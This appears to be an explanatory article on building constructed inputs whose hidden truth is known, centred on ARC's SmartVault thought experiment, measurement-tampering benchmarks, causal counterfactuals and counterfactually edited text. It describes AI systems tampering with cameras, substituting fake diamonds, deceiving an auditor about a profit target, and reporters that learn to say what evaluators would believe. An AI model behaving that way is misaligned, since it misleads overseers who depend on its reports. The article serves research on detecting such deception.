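# Constructing counterfactual and spliced inputs so that the hidden truth is known by design

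## What a constructed input is and why anyone builds one

A constructed input is evidence, such as a video, text or sensor log, that someone has edited, composited, simulated or spliced so that they know a fact that the evidence alone does not settle. Machine learning researchers build these inputs to train and test models. The inputs are most useful when a model may have information that its supervisors lack, because the supervisors then cannot find the right answer just by looking.

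### The diamond and the camera

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a thought experiment in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from theft. It has a camera, many other sensors, and a large set of actuators that can stop a robber if used in the right combination. People do not know how to combine the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

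The system is built around a predictor, a model trained to predict observations. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor outputs the video the camera would go on to show if the system carried out those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a good score.

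Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. Both would produce a video that looks fine, and nothing in the search rules them out. Whether the diamond is really in the room is then a latent fact, meaning a fact about the state of the world that the visible evidence does not settle. The visible evidence is whatever the observer sees, in this case the video.

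A fact can be latent for a person even when the person and the model receive the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser distance readings to a human operator. The operator has every number the drone has but cannot work out an object's shape from them.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and his coauthors think installing them is sensible, but they do not want to rely on this. A capable enough system might tamper with every sensor at once, and they dislike the idea of people adding more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

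They would rather get the answer from the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after elaborate tampering, it is reasonable, though unproven, to think that its computation must somehow take the tampering into account. To extract this information, they add a reporter, which is a model or output head trained to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions about latent facts, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

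### Two reporters that human labels cannot separate

Christiano and colleagues examine what such a reporter would learn to do in a simplified case in which the predictor and the humans each represent the world as a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets can be quite different. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack."

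One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it into the person's terms. Its answer is the one that the predictor's own information implies. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, ignores nearly all of that information and answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone.

The natural way to train a reporter is to collect situations in which people are confident about what happened. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. People label these situations, the reporter learns to match the labels, and its developers hope that it will also answer correctly in harder situations. But a reporter that gives the true answer and one that gives the answer people would reach both match the labels perfectly, because the two answers are the same wherever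 people can see what happened. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, and the labels don't favor either.

Having people label the hard videos as well does not help, because they would mark a convincing fake as the real diamond. Training would then reward the human simulator for matching their labels and penalize the direct translator for answering correctly.

Friedl and colleagues formalize this argument. They call a model that predicts the evaluator's judgments an "evaluation simulator," since the evaluator need not be a person. In their example, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer, all of them right. The model may have learned to recognize correct code, or it may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Their theorem covers any evaluator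 that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between models that do equally well on the training data, it may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator's mistakes do get into the training data, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every sufficiently capable model becomes the evaluation simulator.

The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, because correct labels on easy cases don't guarantee honesty. Something other than the labels, such as a preference for simpler computations, could still lead to an honest outcome. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the problem beyond cameras, using the same pair of reporters to describe language models whose answers suit whatever an evaluator can check.

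### Four cases, two of which tell the reporters apart

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of solutions that outside researchers submitted, compares two worlds in which the camera shows the same picture of a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond is there in the first world and gone in the second. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Adding the two worlds in which the camera shows an empty pedestal gives all four combinations of what the camera shows and whether the diamond is there.

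| What the camera shows | What is true | How it could happen | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | Nobody touched it | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond in place | Diamond gone | A thief left a fake | **Yes** | **No** |
| Empty pedestal | Diamond in place | Someone put a photograph of an empty pedestal in front of the lens | **No** | **Yes** |
| Empty pedestal | Diamond gone | A thief took it in full view | No | No |

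The reporters disagree only when a thief leaves a fake or a photograph hides the diamond. These are divergent cases, meaning inputs where the visible evidence suggests the wrong answer. In the other two cells the evidence matches the truth, so no number of examples from them can distinguish the reporters.

There is good reason to build inputs in which odd footage hides a safe diamond, as well as the fake-diamond inputs that people worry about. A reporter that has merely learned to answer "no" whenever the footage seems odd would pass every test with a fake diamond, but it would fail when the footage is odd and the diamond is safe. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes something similar in a set of stories about an AI with a profit target. In some stories the AI deceives an auditor about having met the target, and in others an outside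 party interferes to make it seem that the AI has failed.

Divergent cases also need their own score. If 50 of 1,000 inputs are divergent, the human simulator gets all 50 wrong but still has an overall accuracy of 95 percent, because it answers the other 950 correctly.

Real datasets show the same effect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, usually with the matching background. Of their 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3 percent accuracy on average, but 60.0 percent on its worst group. The four groups have the same structure as the table, with the background in place of the misleading camera, although nothing is latent here because anyone can see what kind of bird it is. *Automated Background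 Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses the same dataset, and one of its experiments leaves the mismatched birds out of training, which is roughly the position of a developer who has only easy cases to train on.

### A label from the builder's record

So a developer needs divergent cases with correct labels, but people cannot supply those labels by looking at the evidence. Christiano and colleagues hoped that if someone could assemble situations that would fool an observer, and had another way of knowing what really happened, training on them would favor the direct translator.

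Constructing an input is one way to know the hidden truth about it. Someone who has replaced the diamond with a fake does not need to inspect the video to know that the diamond is gone. A label by construction comes from the builder's record of what was done, not from anyone's judgment of the result. It is as accurate as that record, provided the change took effect as intended.

Roger and colleagues built a version of the vault in which each input is a short Python program. The program creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" act on it. At the end, the program prints three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and a description of the vault that should contain the word "Diamond."

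In one example, the code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, rewrites the functions that produce the other two measurements, and removes the diamond. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is safe. But the label depends only on whether a diamond object remains in the list after the code has run, which the builders can check. Fake positives of this kind make up 10 percent of the 20,000 programs in the harder part of the training data.

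Their stories about the profit target are labeled differently. There is no bank account to look up, so the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether the money would really be there. Its answer may well be a good judgment of the finished text, but it is not a label by construction.

Even a perfect record can disagree with a direct translator, because the record gives the truth and the translator gives what the predictor's information implies. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches the model's best guess. If a trick deceives the predictor too, a direct translator will give the wrong answer and training will penalize it for honesty. A useful input therefore gives the predictor some way to infer the latent fact, from the action sequence in the SmartVault and from the code in the Python programs.

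### Four ways to build one

The cheapest option is to edit text, rewriting only the part of a document that determines the answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the verdict of movie reviews with as few changes as possible. In one review, a worker changed the "worst" scenes to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

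A composited image is one picture with part of another placed in it. Pasting a diamond onto a photograph of an empty pedestal would produce the fake diamond case from the table.

A simulator records the exact state of every object, so a builder can change that state and read off the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a small grid world with a diamond, two cameras, and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is gone but other objects with the same color and weight have taken its place, the cameras can still register the same color and the plate the same weight.

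Spliced recordings join pieces that did not occur together. A builder could film the vault on a quiet night and on a night when an actor removes the diamond, then replace the footage of the removal with footage from the quiet night. The floor sensor data would still include the actor's footsteps.

Each method can leave marks. A pasted diamond may have edges that are slightly too sharp, and a splice may add a small jump in the background noise. A construction artifact is a trace of the building process that a model can use in place of the latent fact. Suppose every image of a missing diamond in a training set is a composite and every image of a safe diamond is an untouched photograph. A reporter that detects compositing will then match all the labels, including those on the divergent cases, without using any information about diamonds. It will miss a real theft because the image of one is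 not a composite.

There is evidence that models can pick up such traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The traces did less harm than they might have because the workers had revised some reviews from favorable to unfavorable and others the reverse, so knowing that a review was revised does not reveal whether it is favorable.

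Builders of physics benchmarks also guard against this risk. IntPhys is a set of simulated videos, some of which show impossible events such as an object vanishing, but its training set contains only possible ones. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) explains that a model trained on impossible videos might learn to recognize them by a statistical feature unrelated to physics. For the successor, *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) rendered videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball either keeps its course or changes it, with or without a brick obstacle in its path. The same motion is possible in one video and impossible in another, so a model can't tell which is which from the motion alone. They made all the videos in a game engine, which also avoids the spurious features that come from stitching footage together, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require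 More than Visual Data* (2025).

Anyone who wants to use constructed inputs therefore has to answer three questions. The first is how to build inputs whose appearance differs from the truth while keeping the record of the truth correct. The second is whether these inputs can train a reporter to answer honestly, or at least test whether it does. The third is what traces the construction leaves that a model could detect.

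## Choosing the hidden fact and the cases to build

Before building any inputs, a builder has to choose a hidden fact, list the evidence that normally reveals it, and decide which of that evidence will mislead and what must stay the same. It helps to make these decisions in that order because each one limits the next.

### From the fact to the evidence

The builder starts by writing the latent fact as a question with a definite answer. Asking whether the diamond that was on the pedestal in the first frame is still in the room in the last frame is safer than asking "Is there a diamond in the room?", because the answer to the second question is still "yes" if a thief swaps the diamond for another real one. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case in which someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. People might argue about whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still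 the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues set borderline questions aside and look only for unambiguous failures. A builder also has reason to avoid borderline cases, because they have no correct label to record.

The next step is to list everything that would normally reveal the answer. In a vault, this might include the camera image, the weight on a pressure plate, and the log of commands sent to the machinery. Each of these reaches the observer through a chain of causes, which the builder can break at different points. For example, the recording might come from a source other than the camera, the camera's light sensors might fail, or the camera might be pointing at a picture or have a clear view of a copy. Christiano and colleagues give a similar list for footage of people who seem safe and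 happy, and point out that the faked footage looks normal only because someone did extra work. The builder of a constructed input does that work and keeps a record of it.

The misleading evidence also has to be consistent. If the builder puts a photograph of an empty pedestal in front of the lens, the pressure plate will still register the diamond's weight, and an observer who sees both the camera image and the plate reading will suspect a trick. So the builder can make each item on the list misleading as well, leave it out, or give it only to the model.

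Everything else should stay fixed, or vary in the same way whether the diamond is safe or gone. If all the thefts happen at night, a reporter can match the labels by answering "no" whenever the room is dark. Building the cases also leaves traces, which need to be balanced separately.

### The model needs a way to know

Under the knowability condition, the studied model must have information that settles the hidden fact, even though the observer cannot get the answer from what they see.

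In the SmartVault, the action sequence can meet this condition even when the observer also sees the actions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool a colleague. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The colleague checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator can label the case correctly because they chose the trick, and a good predictor can work out the trick from the actions.

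Suppose a builder flips a coin before the first frame, puts a perfect copy on the pedestal if it lands heads, and leaves no sign of this in the video or the action log. Every label is true, but no reporter can do better than guess. If a reporter scores well above 50 percent on new inputs, it must have found a construction artifact. Training on such inputs can only teach a reporter to guess or to detect artifacts.

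Having the information in the input is necessary, but the predictor also has to make use of it. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a clear failure of honesty only if it meets three criteria:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete and the case is a typical one.
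- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

They do not have a formal definition of "knows," and they leave the final decision to human judgment.

Still, a builder can turn the last criterion into a rough test. They could add a command that makes a robot arm drag a steel file across whatever is on the pedestal, which would scratch glass but not diamond. If the predictor predicts scratches after a swap and none otherwise, it can infer which object is there. If it predicts the same result in both cases, there is little point in using a reporter to extract the difference. Passing the test is not conclusive, because the predictor might infer the swap only when a later frame depends on it, and not when the video ends before the arm picks up the file.

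### Three sources of the true answer

A builder can get the truth about a case from a written record, a replay, or an estimate.

The written record is the simplest, and it is enough for any question about the actual state of the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

A replay is useful for questions about what would have happened, such as whether the alarm would have gone off if the thief had not cut a wire. Or a builder might have sensor data from a quiet night and want to know what the sensors would have recorded if the diamond had been gone. If the night was simulated, the builder can run it again with one change and the same random draws.

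With real recordings, a replay is usually impossible, so the builder might train a model on past recordings to estimate the missing outcome. The estimate may look realistic, but it is much weaker evidence about that particular night than a replay would be.

### Computing what would have happened

Causal inference researchers describe such questions with structural causal models, which give each variable an equation that calculates it from its causes and a noise term standing for everything the model leaves out. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) study a simple example, Y = βX + U, in which X causes Y, β is a fixed number and U is the noise.

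For example, let X be the weight on the vault's pressure plate in grams and Y the plate's output in millivolts. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U is drift from temperature and vibration and averages zero. The diamond weighs 30 grams, and one night the plate reads 67 millivolts. We can work out what it would have read that night if the diamond had been gone in three steps.

1. Infer the noise. The diamond accounts for 2 × 30 = 60 millivolts, so U was 67 − 60 = 7.
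2. Make the change. Set X to 0.
3. Recompute. The plate would have read 2 × 0 + 7 = 7.

The counterfactual reading is 7 because it keeps the drift of that particular night. Two other answers are easy to confuse with it. The first is a prediction from the records, made by averaging past readings of the empty plate. If guards take the diamond out for cleaning only on hot days, and heat raises the reading, that average will be above 0. The second is the effect of an intervention, measured by emptying the plate on randomly chosen nights, which would give an average of 0.

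The calculation works here because we can work out the noise from the reading. Miller and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can be calculated from the observed values whenever the equation can be solved for the noise in this way. The calculation can fail if the plate's output is instead a lamp that lights above 50 millivolts. If the lamp is lit with the diamond in place, we know only that U was above −10, but with the plate empty the lamp would light only if U were above 50. We therefore can't determine whether it would have lit without the diamond.

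Miller and colleagues also found that small language models can learn the three steps from examples. Each prompt contained pairs of X and Y values, a pointer to one pair, and a new value of X. The model had to give the matching Y. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, did this well. But the researchers trained the models on the correct counterfactual answers, which they could calculate because they had written the equations.

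### Why recordings of what happened are not enough

Someone with only recordings has neither the equations nor the counterfactual answers. A theorem in *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, November 2026) shows that no amount of data or model quality would make up for this.

Suppose the pressure plate's drift, U, is as likely to be 7 as −7, and likewise for every other size. In one world, the drift affects loaded and empty plates in the same way. In another, the drift reverses when the plate is empty, so the empty plate reads −U instead of U. Recordings from the two worlds would have identical statistics for both loaded and empty plates. Yet on the night when the loaded plate read 67, the empty plate would have read 7 in the first world and −7 in the second. No recording shows the plate loaded and empty under the same drift, so we cannot tell from the recordings which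 world we are in.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the data are unpaired, so each event appears under only one action. The second is that, for every situation and action, an invertible function turns noise into an outcome, and the noise always comes from the same distribution. Call the functions for two actions T₁ and T₂. If the outcome under action 1 was y, the model recovers the noise from y and puts it into T₂, so its counterfactual for action 2 is T₂(T₁⁻¹(y)).

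Suppose we relabel the noise for each action with functions G₁ and G₂ that leave its distribution unchanged, such as flipping the sign of a symmetric drift. Each action still produces the same distribution of outcomes as before, but the counterfactual becomes T₂(G₂(G₁⁻¹(T₁⁻¹(y)))), which generally differs from the original unless G₁ and G₂ are the same. A model could therefore match the probability of every recorded outcome and still give the wrong counterfactual. Only worlds without noise are entirely free of this problem.

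Balestriero and colleagues also calculate how large the error can be. In their example, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome under action 1 is U. Under action 2 it is U in one world and 1 − U in the other. If action 1 gives 0.9, the counterfactual outcome under action 2 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the safest guess is 0.5. Even with unlimited unpaired data, any method has an average squared error of at least 1/12 in the worse of the two worlds. Always guessing 0.5 achieves this minimum, so using the observed outcome cannot reduce the worst-case error.

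The theorem matters when a learned model supplies either the label or sensor data meant to show the same night with one change. It does not affect labels that come from a written record.

Paired simulator runs show what the same noise does under both actions, which the recordings do not. To score their predictions, Balestriero and colleagues restored a complete snapshot of the simulator, kept the same hidden disturbance, and ran it with different actions. Doing this with the pressure plate would show directly whether the empty plate reads 7 or −7. The result would apply to a real vault only as far as the simulator resembles it.

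### When an estimate might do

Knowing something about the physics can also help estimate the outcome of the action not taken. Balestriero and colleagues propose starting with the observed outcome, adding the model's prediction for the other action, and subtracting its prediction for the action taken. For the pressure plate, the observed outcome with the diamond is 67, and the model predicts 60 with the diamond and 0 without it, so the estimate without it is 67 + (0 − 60) = 7. The estimate is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount under both actions. It is nearly exact over short periods if the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces, like a boat's engine and a hidden current.

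They tested the method on simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, and measured R², the share of the variation in the true outcomes that the predictions explain. On four simulators, R² was 86 to 96 percent, compared with 38 to 46 percent for the same models without the observed outcome.

A theft involves the kinds of events that the method handles badly. When a simulated pusher might or might not touch a block, the method's estimates of the block's velocity were worse than estimates that ignored the outcome, even when the simulator supplied exact average predictions. A robot hand touching a diamond raises the same difficulty. The method also failed when the disturbance scaled the command, as a worn motor does. It doesn't work on raw pixels either. On images of a boat, it left a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

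A builder can detect some of these failures from recordings, but confirming that an estimate is accurate requires paired runs or independent knowledge of how the disturbance acts. Estimates may be good enough for adding variety to smooth sensor readings, but they are a poor source of labels.

### A design sheet for the vault

The following sheet is for an imaginary project in a simulated vault. A robot arm works at the pedestal, and a chute leads out of the building. In every run, a shutter covers the camera lens for ten seconds while the arm moves, so the footage never shows what the arm does.

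| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Latent fact | Is the diamond that was on the pedestal in the first frame inside the vault in the last frame? |
| Evidence that normally reveals it | Camera video, pressure plate, a counter in the chute, the log of arm commands |
| Evidence that misleads | The video after the shutter opens, in two of the four endings |
| Evidence left out | The plate and the counter, which would expose the tricks |
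| What the observer gets | The whole video |
| What the predictor gets | The video up to the moment the shutter closes, and the full command log |
| What stays fixed | Starting scene, lighting, random draws, video length, number of commands |
| Source of the label | The diamond's position in the simulator at the last frame |
| Test of the predictor | Extra commands clear the lens and drag a file across the object. The predictor has to predict the resulting video. |
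| Borderline cases | If the diamond gets stuck in the mouth of the chute, the builder discards all four runs from that scene |

The builder makes 1,000 starting scenes and runs each with all four endings, giving 4,000 inputs. Half of the scenes are for training and half for testing, so no scene appears in both.

| What the camera shows at the end | What is true | What the arm does behind the shutter | Training | Test |
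|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond in place | Lifts the diamond and puts it back | 500 | 500 |
| Diamond in place | Diamond gone | Drops the diamond down the chute and puts a glass copy on the pedestal | 500 | 500 |
| Empty pedestal | Diamond in place | Slides a photograph of the empty pedestal in front of the lens | 500 | 500 |
| Empty pedestal | Diamond gone | Drops the diamond down the chute | 500 | 500 |

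With equal counts, what the camera shows is uncorrelated with whether the diamond is there. A human simulator would get 1,000 of the 2,000 test inputs right. A reporter that answers "no" whenever it detects a trick, and otherwise goes by the video, would get 1,500 right and miss only the 500 photographs.

Larger cells let the builder measure such failures more precisely. If a reporter gets 90 percent of a cell's inputs right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points with 500 inputs and about 8 points with 50. Because the counts are equal, the diamond is gone in half of the training inputs, far more often than in a real vault. A reporter trained on them may overestimate the chance of theft when the evidence is unclear, so its developers would need to adjust its probabilities before using it.

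## Editing text so that the answer changes

The vault on the design sheet requires a simulator, but a counterfactual text requires only a document and someone to edit it. The reversed movie reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected are an example of counterfactually augmented data, which consists of documents paired with edited copies that have a different correct label.

### Changing the verdict and little else

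The workers had to edit each review so that it deserved the opposite label, stayed coherent, and contained no unnecessary changes. Without the last requirement, a worker could have written a new review.

One favorable review called the film *Election* "highly fascinating" and "thoroughly captivating," and praised its "deep and realistic view." The worker changed "fascinating" to "expected" and "captivating" to "mind numbing," put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes, and added "(who are they kidding?)." The revised review still calls *Election* a thriller-drama, but its opinion of the film is now negative.

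Usually, more than one small edit can change the answer. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers to edit and compared where they made changes. The overlap averaged only 25.5 percent and was lower for longer reviews.

Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents per revision. The researchers then read all the revisions and rejected about 2 percent, including some that had not changed the verdict. Each revision's label therefore came from the instruction to the worker, and the researchers confirmed it by reading the revision.

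Anyone who reads the edited reviews can see the verdict, so it isn't hidden. To change a hidden fact, the builder has to edit something the observer doesn't see. Suppose each input is a short text with two parts, a description of the camera footage for the observer and a command log that only the predictor gets. In the original, the log records that the arm put the diamond back on the pedestal. Changing "the diamond" to "the glass copy" in the log, while leaving the description of the footage alone, creates a divergent case.

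### Training on one version and testing on the other

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised reviews, or both, and tested each classifier on both original and revised reviews. The models were a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a weight for each word; a small neural network called a Bi-LSTM; and BERT. These models are old, but the results show what edited copies can do. The table gives accuracy in percent.

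| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

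The SVM trained on original reviews performed at about chance on revised ones. It had learned, among other things, that "horror" is a sign of a negative review and "romantic" a sign of a positive one. A worker who reverses the verdict on a horror film has no reason to remove the word "horror," so in the combined set of original and revised reviews, the word appears equally often with both verdicts and no longer helps predict them.

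Adding more original reviews did not have this effect (last row). The SVM and BERT scored a point or two lower on original reviews when trained on the combined set than when trained on the same number of originals. But the combined set usually helped on other kinds of text. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3 to 82.9 percent on tweets.

The researchers also tried natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. BERT trained on about 1,700 original pairs got 72.2 percent of ordinary test pairs right, but only 39.7 percent of pairs whose premise a worker had revised. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised accuracy on the revised pairs to 54.3 percent, while training on 8,300 pairs that included revisions raised it to 64.6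 percent.

### Contrast sets, for testing only

Edited copies can also serve purely as a test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset builders edit examples from their test set in small ways that usually change the correct answer. The edited versions of one original example form a contrast set. The editors are experts on the task and don't look at any model's answers, so that the examples do not target one model's quirks.

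One test of grammar starts with the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders," where "with local US commanders" describes the talks. Changing the ending to "with great urgency" makes it describe the demanding instead. A program that always attaches "with" to the nearest noun will get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

Gardner and colleagues report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On the grammar test, a parser that scored 95.7 percent on a standard benchmark had a consistency of 17.3 percent. Each sentence had only two plausible attachments, so the parser was rarely changing its answer when the meaning changed.

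The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models did worse on every contrast set than on the original test. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the originals to 84.2 percent on the edited versions. People scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edits, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

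Consistency would also be a useful score for the vault, where each starting scene has four endings. The human simulator and the reporter that answers "no" whenever it detects a trick would both score zero, because each fails at least one ending in every scene.

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power," because the editors cannot try every possible change. Failing a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the task properly, but a model that passes may still fail on an edit the set doesn't include.

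### The dispute over training

It is less clear whether edited copies are worth training on. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this on natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. They trained it on 8,300 pairs from Kaushik's dataset, 8,300 ordinary pairs, or only the 1,700 originals the workers had started from, and tested it on sentence pairs from a much wider range of writing.

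The edited data did no better than the same amount of ordinary data. It beat the 1,700 originals, but perhaps only because there was more of it. An edited pair repeats most of its original's words, and the edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to prefer edits.

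On one test, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on either of the other two sets. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" is also relevant, because changing it to "three" would have made the hypothesis false too. But "two" appears in both the true and the false hypothesis, so it seems irrelevant.

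The same cancellation that made "horror" useless for predicting a review's verdict removes the influence of whatever the editor leaves unchanged, whether or not it affects the answer. Joshi and He prove in a simple linear model that editing all the valid features stops the model from relying on the misleading ones. If the edits change only some of the valid features, the unedited ones look like misleading features, and the model can end up worse than if it had been trained without any edits.

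They then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. After training on edits that only insert words, the model scored 79.3 percent on new insertions but 55.0 percent on edits that add or remove a negation. It scored 69.3 percent on the negation edits after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Accuracy on the wider range of writing rose when the researchers added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

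For inference, the edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. It also helped weaker models more. In one comparison, BERT scored 60.2 percent with edits and 59.7 without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0 with edits and 73.8 without. Joshi and He also found that hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the originals, which confirmed the suspicion about negative words.

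The strongest defense came from Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They consider one feature that determines the label and another that only tends to occur with the first, as a film's genre might occur with a reviewer's opinion. A linear model that measured the first feature perfectly would give the second no weight. But real models measure the first imperfectly, so they use the second to compensate. Editing the first feature while holding the second fixed breaks the connection between the second and the label.

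If this is right, the words that people pick out as decisive should matter most on unfamiliar text. To test this, the researchers replaced words in the training data with random ones. An SVM trained on intact movie reviews scored 79.9 percent on Yelp reviews. Randomizing the decisive words lowered its score by about 28.7 points, while randomizing all the others raised it by 1.5 points. The results for inference were less clear, because randomizing the other words also lowered BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, by 2.3 to 5.5 points, though randomizing the decisive words lowered it by 21.3 to 31.5. The researchers call their analysis speculative.

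These results are consistent with Joshi and He, because people can be good at finding words that matter and still miss others that matter just as much. The gains on sentiment and the null result on inference are also compatible, since the benefit depends on the task and on how many ways of changing the answer the edits cover.

Variety therefore matters more than volume in a set of vault logs. If the diamond always leaves through the chute, a reporter may learn to look only for the chute and miss a guard who pockets the diamond. The builder of the logs should include many kinds of theft and hold some kinds back for testing.

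### Letting a model make the edits

Human edits are slow, so researchers have tried to automate them, with mixed early results. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger, more natural changes than minimal edits, and its edits outperformed human ones in some settings. *CREST* (2023) reports that valid machine edits equal to only 4 percent of a movie review dataset helped more on unfamiliar data than human edits did, but that performance on such data began to fall as the share rose to 85 percent. The machine edits in *CORE* (2022) were noisier than data made under human supervision.

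A more recent pipeline appears in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), a study of how to make language models rely on the passages they receive. It changes a passage and the answer that the passage supports, rather than a model's own reasoning or dialogue. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, does most of the work:

1. The pipeline starts with a question, its correct answer and a supporting passage. If the answer is true or false, the pipeline reverses it. For any other answer, GPT-4o invents a plausible wrong one.
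2. In the same session, GPT-4o writes a reference passage of about 100 words that supports the wrong answer. The passage has to read like an excerpt from Wikipedia and must not mention the original answer.
3. A fresh session of GPT-4o gets the question, the new passage and both answers. It has to choose the answer that the passage directly supports, and the prompt tells it that correctness does not matter.
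4. The pipeline keeps the example only if GPT-4o chooses the wrong answer.

Of the true-or-false examples, 95.5 percent passed the check, as did 97.9 percent of the rest. About 29,000 examples remained, at a total cost of $77.83, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

The check can catch a passage that supports the original answer instead of the new one. Because it runs in a fresh session, GPT-4o has no record of which answer the passage was meant to support. But the check does not test whether the wrong answer is really wrong. Suppose the question asks for a moon of Jupiter, the original answer is Europa, and GPT-4o gives Ganymede as the wrong answer. A passage about Ganymede would support that answer and pass the check, although both answers are correct. The pass rates therefore measure only how often the passage matched the new answer.

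The check has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o must choose one of the answers, so a vague passage that supports neither can still pass. And the prompt always lists the original answer as A and the invented one as B, so any tendency to choose B would raise the pass rate. Randomizing the order and adding "neither" as an option would help with both. Even then, a passage could pass with a construction artifact, such as a style that shows a machine wrote it.

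The right label also depends on what the builder wants to teach. The new passage is visible evidence for a false answer. Training a model to give that answer teaches it to follow the passage, much as a human simulator goes by the video. To train a reporter that tells the truth about the world, the builder would label the same passage with the original answer. This only makes sense if the model could know that answer some other way, such as from earlier training.

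The researchers who built the pipeline trained Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, with the invented answers as targets. Its average score on 11 question-answering tests was 59.2 after training on the original examples and 53.6 after training on the invented ones. The invented examples worked less well even for teaching the model to follow a passage. On a test designed to expose models that ignore the passage they are given, it scored 75.1 after training on the original examples and 62.6 after training on the invented ones.

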